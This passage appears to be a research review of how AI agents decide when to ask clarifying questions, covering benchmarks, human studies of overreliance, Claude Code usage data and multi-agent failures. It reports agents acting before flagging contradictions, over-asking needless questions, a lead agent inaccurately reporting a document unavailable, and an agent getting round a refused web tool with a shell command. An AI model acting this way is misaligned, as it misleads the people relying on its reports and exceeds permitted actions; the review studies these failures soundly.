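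In AgentAbstain, 17 models averaged 80.6% on the versions where they should act and 59.1% on those where they should hold back. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired score, 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. When the only problem was a missing detail in the request, paired scores ranged from 34.2% to 69.4%. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already received it in a tool's output. Reviewing the findings before the agent acts might catch some of these cases, but reviewing the final message would be too late.

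Agents that seldom ask questions may also ask poor ones. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks, each given in its original wording and as phrased by four simulated people of different ages, incomes and expertise. In 3,330 runs the agents asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every five runs. Only 24% of the questions were about a requirement that the user had left out.

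Better questions would have solved only part of the problem there. Average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original wording to 44.1% with the personal versions. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on the requirements the user raised but got at least one wrong. Of these cases, 17.1% lost points solely because of something the user never mentioned. This share was 22.9% for the simulated older users and 6.2% for the experts, so good clarifying questions might most help the users who write the least complete requests.

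### How often agents ask too much

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked questions most persistently in the February 2026 tests by Pu and colleagues. The table gives the share of runs with each fault, counting only runs in which the agent asked at least one question.

| Model | Over-clarification | Under-clarification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 25% |
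| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 31% |

The right-hand column leaves out runs in which the agent asked nothing, so it understates under-clarification by models that rarely ask. On the software tasks, for instance, Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything, so none of those runs could count as under-clarification. The agents were also told that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask for it. Real requests come without this warning, so these models would probably ask less in ordinary use.

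Pu and colleagues measure efficiency as the improvement in the success rate divided by the number of questions. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that requires agents to choose among many tools, being able to ask questions raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points. Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 gained 0.07, so GPT-5.2 asked roughly two and a half times as many questions for the same improvement.

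But a low gain per question isn't always a reason to ask less. On the software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in 11% and gained nothing. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question on the office tasks, 0.24 points, because it asked in only 18% of runs, and its total gain was 4.8 points. An agent can get a high ratio by asking only its best question, even if the next one would also have been worth the interruption.

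### What an answer is worth to the agent

Answers from the user can make a large difference when the request leaves out information the model needs. Across the checkpoints that nine models reached in DiscoBench, the models succeeded 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked the user, far more often than when they guessed. The comparison favors asking, because the models chose where to ask and the researchers built every ambiguity so that one clue from the user would resolve it. Still, the difference was at least 26 percentage points for every model, which is hard to explain by choice of checkpoint alone.

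Asking a needless question can make an agent less likely to complete a task. In PersonaCUABench, Li and colleagues forced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. With personal phrasing, completion barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%. With the original wording, which already contained everything the task required, completion of the action tasks fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, a drop of four tasks out of 36. Completion fell because the simulated user answered with constraints that weren't in the instructions. The agent followed them, and the checker marked it down.

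For a similar reason, asking more doesn't always improve the final result. Tao and colleagues reminded ten models that a question might be ambiguous. Average detection F1 rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, but accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as often, and its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. To benefit from a clue, an agent still has to use it correctly through the rest of a long search.

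### Instructions, planning and more data

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to clarify before it starts. *iPrefBench* added a phase in which the agent read the request and the user's history, identified what the history couldn't settle, and asked about it. With this phase, Claude Sonnet 5 obtained 67 more of the details it could learn only by asking, but it also asked 111 more needless questions. Qwen3.8-27B had a better ratio, with 54 more details and 40 more needless questions. Both models completed more tasks, but neither got better at telling necessary questions from needless ones, and Sonnet's precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%.

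Pu and colleagues instead varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about how busy the user was. It asked 124 questions over 300 runs when the user was described as a busy executive, 186 when there was no description, and 266 when the user was described as a supervisor waiting to help. Average partial credit rose by 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 points respectively. The 62 extra questions in the second case added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. Sonnet also asked less often when the deleted detail didn't matter, so it was partly able to distinguish serious gaps from minor ones.

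The same study tested self-assessment, a form of reflection loop, with GPT-5.2 on the office tasks. One version of the agent assessed its own work after acting, following the Reflexion method of Shinn and colleagues. When it could ask a user questions, it solved 40.0% of the tasks and asked in 68% of runs, compared with 40.3% and 73% for the plain agent. A version that wrote an explicit plan solved 37.3% and asked in 80% of runs. On the 15 tasks where the deleted detail made no difference, the planning version asked in 88% of runs and the plain agent in 58%, so planning seems to have mostly added unnecessary questions.

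The remedy closest to the Personal Health Agent's is to give the system more of the user's data. *iPrefBench* varied how much of the user's history the agent received. With the 50 most relevant events, Qwen3.8-27B's score on details it could infer from the history rose from 35% to 63%, and the full history of 3,051 events didn't raise it further. With more history, agents asked fewer questions, and a larger share of those questions were necessary. But Qwen's recall of details it could learn only by asking fell from 33.6% to 21.2%, presumably because it relied on the history even for details the history didn't cover.

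Asking too little is the main risk for a review step whose only stated purpose is to stop questions that data can answer. A reviewer could remove a question about the user's bedtime and, by the same reasoning, one about what keeps the user awake.

### Calculating when to ask

A system can also estimate how much a question would tell it. Expected information gain uses entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities p, then H = −Σ p log₂ p, and the gain from a question is:

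Expected information gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose the sleep assistant thinks the user stays up because of work (50%), television (25%) or a child who wakes (25%). These invented figures give 1.5 bits of uncertainty. If the assistant asks, "Is it work?", a "yes" leaves no uncertainty and a "no" leaves two equally likely reasons, or 1 bit. On average, 0.5 bits remain, so the question gains 1 bit. Asking "What keeps you up?" gains the full 1.5 bits if the user names one of the three reasons.

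Suppose the assistant also thinks there is a 60% chance that the user's bedtime is irregular. Asking about that would gain 0.97 bits, almost as much as the question about work, and the formula doesn't include the fact that the band already holds the answer. If the system puts its follow-up questions to the data agent first, the uncertainty about bedtime disappears and the calculation no longer favours asking the user. Otherwise, the system needs a separate rule, such as the instruction in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that excludes questions about data that tools can retrieve. Even then, a large gain in information may not change the advice, and the value-of-information rule measures that effect on the advice.

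Another approach sets different penalties for the two errors. Let c be the penalty for a needless question, m the penalty for missing a necessary one, and p the probability that only the user can supply something the task needs. Asking has the lower expected penalty when:

p > c / (c + m)

If a needless question and a missed detail are penalized equally, the system should ask when it estimates a more than 50% chance that the question is necessary. If a missed detail is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 20%. Reinforcement learning can build in the same asymmetry by subtracting more from the reward for one error than the other. The model then doesn't have to output a probability, which helps because the probabilities models output are often unreliable.

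In *iPrefBench*, the clarification phase removed 67 missed details for Claude Sonnet 5 but added 111 needless questions, so it was worthwhile only if a missed detail was at least 1.7 times as bad as a needless question. For Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 0.7. Avoiding a wrong flight date would easily justify the phase in both models, but avoiding a slightly less suitable playlist probably wouldn't justify it in Sonnet. A developer might also accept a needless question to avoid recommending an early bedtime to a night-shift nurse.

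A large penalty for missed questions can encourage a model to ask every time. Training on pairs like those in AgentAbstain would remove that incentive, because always asking would lose the reward on half of the tasks.

### What simulated users get wrong

Most of these benchmarks instruct the simulated user to answer only what the agent asks, so that the agent gets no credit for details it didn't request. *iPrefBench* reports a manual check of 89 exchanges, which found 86 of them sound. In one of the other three, the simulated user volunteered a detail that the agent hadn't requested. The remaining two came from tasks where the agent had nothing to ask. The simulated user had no scripted answers to needless questions, so it made up answers with no basis in the user's profile.

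The error rate of two in 89 is likely to rise with the number of needless questions, which is what the test is meant to measure. An invented answer can also change the task. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask an unnecessary question, the simulated user replied with new constraints. A real user might also add a constraint when asked, but then the agent would be right to follow it and the checker would be wrong.

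Researchers can limit the problem. For the tool-use tasks, Pu and colleagues told the simulated user that if the original task didn't contain the answer, it should say it wasn't sure or couldn't remember.

Bogavelli and colleagues have a model check each conversation for departures from the script before scoring the agent. They re-ran 12.0% of trials across four voice systems after this check, almost always because the simulated caller had drifted from its goal. Without the check, those errors would have counted against the agents. Seven people separately reviewed 50 airline calls and found the simulated caller realistic and faithful to its goal in all of them.

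A simulated user can follow its script faithfully and still not behave like a person. Li and colleagues cite a study that replaced the simulated customers in another benchmark with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and their opening requests were more complete. If a test's opening requests are too complete, they leave out less information than real users' requests do, and the test understates how often an agent has to ask.

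Ratings from simulated users are even less dependable. In PersonaCUABench, two human annotators rated 990 results for satisfaction on a five-point scale. Each matched the simulated user's rating only about 37% of the time and came within one point just under 80% of the time. Differences of a few tenths of a point between agents are therefore weak evidence about real satisfaction. None of these benchmarks can measure how annoying a third or fourth question is.

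### Questions that another agent could have answered

The Personal Health Agent's reflection step involves a choice between asking another agent and asking the user. None of the six benchmarks in this section directly scores that choice. In *iPrefBench*, the agent receives the user's whole history as text, so it never has to decide which agent to ask. The paper also compares the benchmark with 20 others by whether their tasks omit details the agent can infer, whether they omit details it can learn only by asking, and whether they judge questions by necessity. The comparison has no category for details held by another agent.

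Pu and colleagues' flag for discoverable information comes closest. It marks questions to the user that the agent could have answered by exploring its environment, so it would cover a bedtime stored in a database. But their main results combine this flag with two others for badly aimed questions, and a single agent did all the exploring, so the results don't show how an orchestrator would choose between asking a supporting agent and asking the user.

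A modest change to *iPrefBench* would test it. Researchers could remove the history from the main agent's text and put it behind a data agent that answers questions about it. The existing labels would then support four counts:

| Detail | The system asks the data agent | The system asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| Inferable from the history | Correct | Over-asking |
| Known only to the user | Wasted follow-up question | Correct |

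The test would need to count guesses separately for each kind of detail. Running it with and without the review step would then show how many questions the review moved from the right-hand column to the left, and how many of those it should not have moved.

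## Studies of real users and deployed assistants

Simulated users answer every question without tiring and never have to decide how carefully to read the reply. In an experiment with 180 people, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Is That Clear?*) found that clarifying questions made participants more satisfied with the assistant and less likely to check its answers.

### People check less after answering questions

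Each participant made three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, buying a car or planning a trip to New York. Every decision had three parts, and each part paired a fixed requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. For a smart lock, for example, installation had to happen within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

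Half of the participants received the assistant's recommendation straight away. The others first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. In both groups, each participant got three recommendations, of which one met every requirement and two each broke one. For example, a faulty plan for the smart lock might let the participant install it themselves but take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch any of these faults by comparing the recommendation with the requirements.

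| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using a recommendation unchanged, out of 100 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me", out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
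| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Faulty recommendations where the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the last, though several only just reach the usual threshold.

Participants who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They named the fault in 23% of the first group of cases and 37% of the second. Participants who had answered no questions accepted 39% of faulty recommendations, so nearly all of the increase in acceptance came from faults in the parts the assistant had asked about.

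The questions made people more likely to accept both correct and faulty recommendations. Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct ones and by 13 points for faulty ones (from 39% to 52%), so people did not become noticeably worse at telling the two apart. If that holds elsewhere, an assistant that asks questions has to give a quarter fewer faulty answers (0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75) to keep the number of mistakes users accept the same.

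Some of the extra acceptance came from a better fit to participants' preferences, which is the purpose of clarifying questions. Without questions, the assistant chose among the open preferences at random, and participants asked for changes for reasons of taste in 19% of trials, compared with 11% after questions. But a better fit doesn't explain why participants missed a two-week delivery time.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question and seeing the answer in the reply may make a topic feel settled, or people may read a passage less critically because it suits them. The experiment can't separate the two. This matters for a reflection loop because, if personal fit is enough to make people less careful, a reply that draws on the band's sleep records would have the same effect without asking the user anything.

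The researchers suggest that assistants run extra automatic checks on the parts of a reply that use the user's answers. A review step is a natural place for these checks, but the Personal Health Agent's reflection prompt doesn't include them.

### What satisfaction ratings leave out

A developer who compared only satisfaction would have chosen the version with questions and missed the 13-point rise in accepted faults. Other ratings would not have helped much. Trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, and people rated faulty recommendations only 0.35 points less useful than correct ones on a seven-point scale. Asking people how careful they are would not have been a reliable check either, since 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI.

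*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also recommends tracking which sources users open and what they ask afterwards, because heavy reliance with little checking can be a warning sign. But these signals can be ambiguous. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the share of recommendations for which people opened a source fell from 46% to 37%, not a significant difference. Follow-up requests fell from 54% of trials to 40%, but people may make fewer requests either because they are content or because they have stopped looking.

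Planting known errors gives a clearer measure because researchers can count how many mistakes users accept. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a similar design for information searches, in which 199 participants each saw correct answers half of the time while software logged the web pages they visited. A similar test of an assistant that gives health advice would need volunteers who know that some answers may be wrong.

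The effect of needless questions on satisfaction is unknown, because every question in the experiment was about something only the participant could decide. If people also felt understood when asked about a bedtime the band had already logged, an assistant that asks too many questions would get higher satisfaction scores. The Personal Health Agent's raters can't settle this, because they never had to answer any questions.

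The participants, who earned about £3 each, also faced no consequences from their decisions in the experiment. People might check more carefully before they rent a real apartment.

### The effort of answering, and what makes a question good

Participants rated the two questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. But these were unusually good questions. GPT-5 wrote 54 candidates, and two researchers rated them and kept the best one for each part of each decision. Each question offered two options, with a benefit and a drawback for each, so participants only had to pick. An open-ended question such as "What keeps you up on the late nights?" takes more thought and some typing.

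Zheng and colleagues review earlier studies with people, which found larger drawbacks to asking questions. In web search, good clarifying questions led people to explore a subject in more depth and find better results, while poor ones hindered the search. Hu and colleagues (2024) studied conversational agents that interview people and found that designers had to balance the relevance of a follow-up question, the richness of the answer and the effort of answering. Another study found that clarifying questions raised users' trust and confidence but took more mental effort.

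That gain in trust seems to conflict with the unchanged trust scores in the newer experiment, but the two may measure different things. When Zheng and colleagues asked whether the questions had made people trust the final response more, 81% agreed. People may have trusted that one answer more without changing their opinion of the assistant. The experiment used only two questions per decision, so it also can't show when users begin to tire of answering.

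### How often a deployed agent stops to ask

Experiments like these fix the number of questions in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead examines how often an agent asks in ordinary use, drawing on about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster with complexity than their interruptions did.

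Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons on both sides into groups. The table gives the most common.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect diagnostics or the results of tests | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
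| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the user can provide credentials and approval, so most of the 23% of stops where the agent asked for them look necessary. The 21% where it asked for diagnostic information or test results are most like the bedtime question. Some of those results may have existed only on a machine the agent could not reach, but it could perhaps have run other tests itself. The agent may also have made the opposite error, guessing when it should have asked, in cases where users interrupted to supply missing context, although that group of interruptions also includes plain corrections.

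Anthropic could count from its logs how often Claude Code asked questions, but judging whether each one was needed would require checking whether the answer was already in the code, the conversation or an available tool. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may affect the figures. Claude Code asked more often on more complex tasks, which the company interprets as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but an agent with a small, fixed chance of asking at every step would also ask more during longer tasks.

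People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, a share that rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, people simply checked less. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but a person given a plausible sleep plan can't test it as quickly.

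### Failures in records of agent teams

Users see only the questions that agents ask them, so whether agents question one another properly is visible only in traces, the step-by-step records of a run. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) presents a widely used classification of the failures found in traces. Several of its categories describe failures in the reflection loop, including agents that don't ask for clarification, runs that stop too early, and checks that are missing or wrong.

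#### Agents that don't ask

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private files and could message the others. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and often worked for different people or companies. Many lead agents contacted nobody, even though they could list the other agents and what each one did. Whether a lead contacted other agents depended mostly on whether the task's wording named the documents those agents held.

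In one legal task, the lead agent reported that a commitment letter was not available. One of the three agents it could reach had the letter, but the lead had contacted none of them. The grader still gave its work 0.74 out of 1, so a developer who looked only at the score would not have noticed the mistake. Lead agents also filed their work before replies arrived, and did so more often in larger teams.

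No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, which allowed false reports to spread. In one case, the only agent that could reach the web tried its built-in tool twice, was refused both times, and told the requesting agent that it had no access. In another run, an agent in the same role used a shell command instead and found the answer.

The same mistake could defeat the sleep assistant's review. If the data agent wrongly replied that the band had no bedtimes, the reviewer would conclude that only the user could supply them and let the needless question through. The reviewer might avoid this by asking the data agent what it had tried. The reviewer is less likely to fail by not asking any agent, because its prompt lists the supporting agents and tells it to consider questions for them. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that explicit wording like this gets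 agents to ask. They claim that these failures occur, but not how often they would in any particular product.

#### Agents that don't recover

The largest recent study to report percentages is *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which covers 3,211 failed debates between agents on benchmark questions. In 94.9% of them, the agents failed to recover from an error or ignored a correction. That figure means little on its own, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has by definition not recovered. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful.

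| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recover or correct | 37% | 94% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| A wrong reading of the question that persists | 8% | 60% |
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, and 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error of some kind. The two groups differed in what happened after a mistake, when a review step is supposed to act. But the failed debates often already had a form of review, since every agent could read and criticise the others' answers. Adding more discussion by increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, whereas letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

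A language model assigned most of these labels. It agreed well with human annotators on broad categories (F1 score of 0.91) and somewhat less well on narrow ones (0.84). The model had no information about how the successful debates ended. If it had that information for the failed debates, hindsight may have widened the gap. *MAESTRO* (2026) also found that different judge models could disagree about the specific cause of a failure when given identical answers.

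#### A cheap fix to test

Having to communicate can make agents less accurate. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave 11 models puzzles that a single agent could usually solve, then split the information between two copies of the same model. The weakest models' success rate fell by roughly half. Failed pairs were more likely to invent facts, and less likely to ask each other specific questions, combine what they knew or recompute the answer.

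Adding four instructions, one for each of these faults, recovered about 38% of the loss. Leaving out the instruction to question the partner reduced the recovery to 18%, and leaving out the instruction to recompute reduced it to 10%. The margins of error are wide, about 13 to 14 points either way, and puzzles differ greatly from health advice. Still, a developer could try both instructions in a reviewer's prompt in an afternoon.

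### What running several agents costs

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), which describes the feature that lets Claude research a question with several agents, reports that one agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about fifteen times as many. These figures imply that a team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. They are averages from real use rather than a controlled comparison, and people presumably give a research team harder questions than they type into a chat.

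A team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to the team's ability to use more tokens. It concludes that a task must be valuable enough to justify the cost of those tokens, and that teams are poorly suited to work with many dependencies between agents. The models in that test are now several generations old, so the size of the gain may have changed more than the reasons for it.

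Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent research system sometimes started 50 agents for a simple query or kept searching after they had enough to answer. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one agent researched the car industry's shortage of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. In response, Anthropic added limits to the lead agent's prompt. A search for a simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison gets two to four agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and only complex research gets more than ten agents.

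Waiting time was a separate problem. The lead agent had to wait for every agent in a batch to finish and could not redirect any of them, so one slow search could hold up the whole system. During the Personal Health Agent's review, the user also has to wait while the data agent answers.

By these standards, "How can I improve my sleep?" may justify one data agent, but not a research team. In later guidance, Anthropic recommends a separate agent for lookups that produce more than 1,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant material, when it is clear what to extract. A month of fitness-band readings fits that description. The data agent can read them all and return only the bedtimes, so the coach doesn't have to process the rest.
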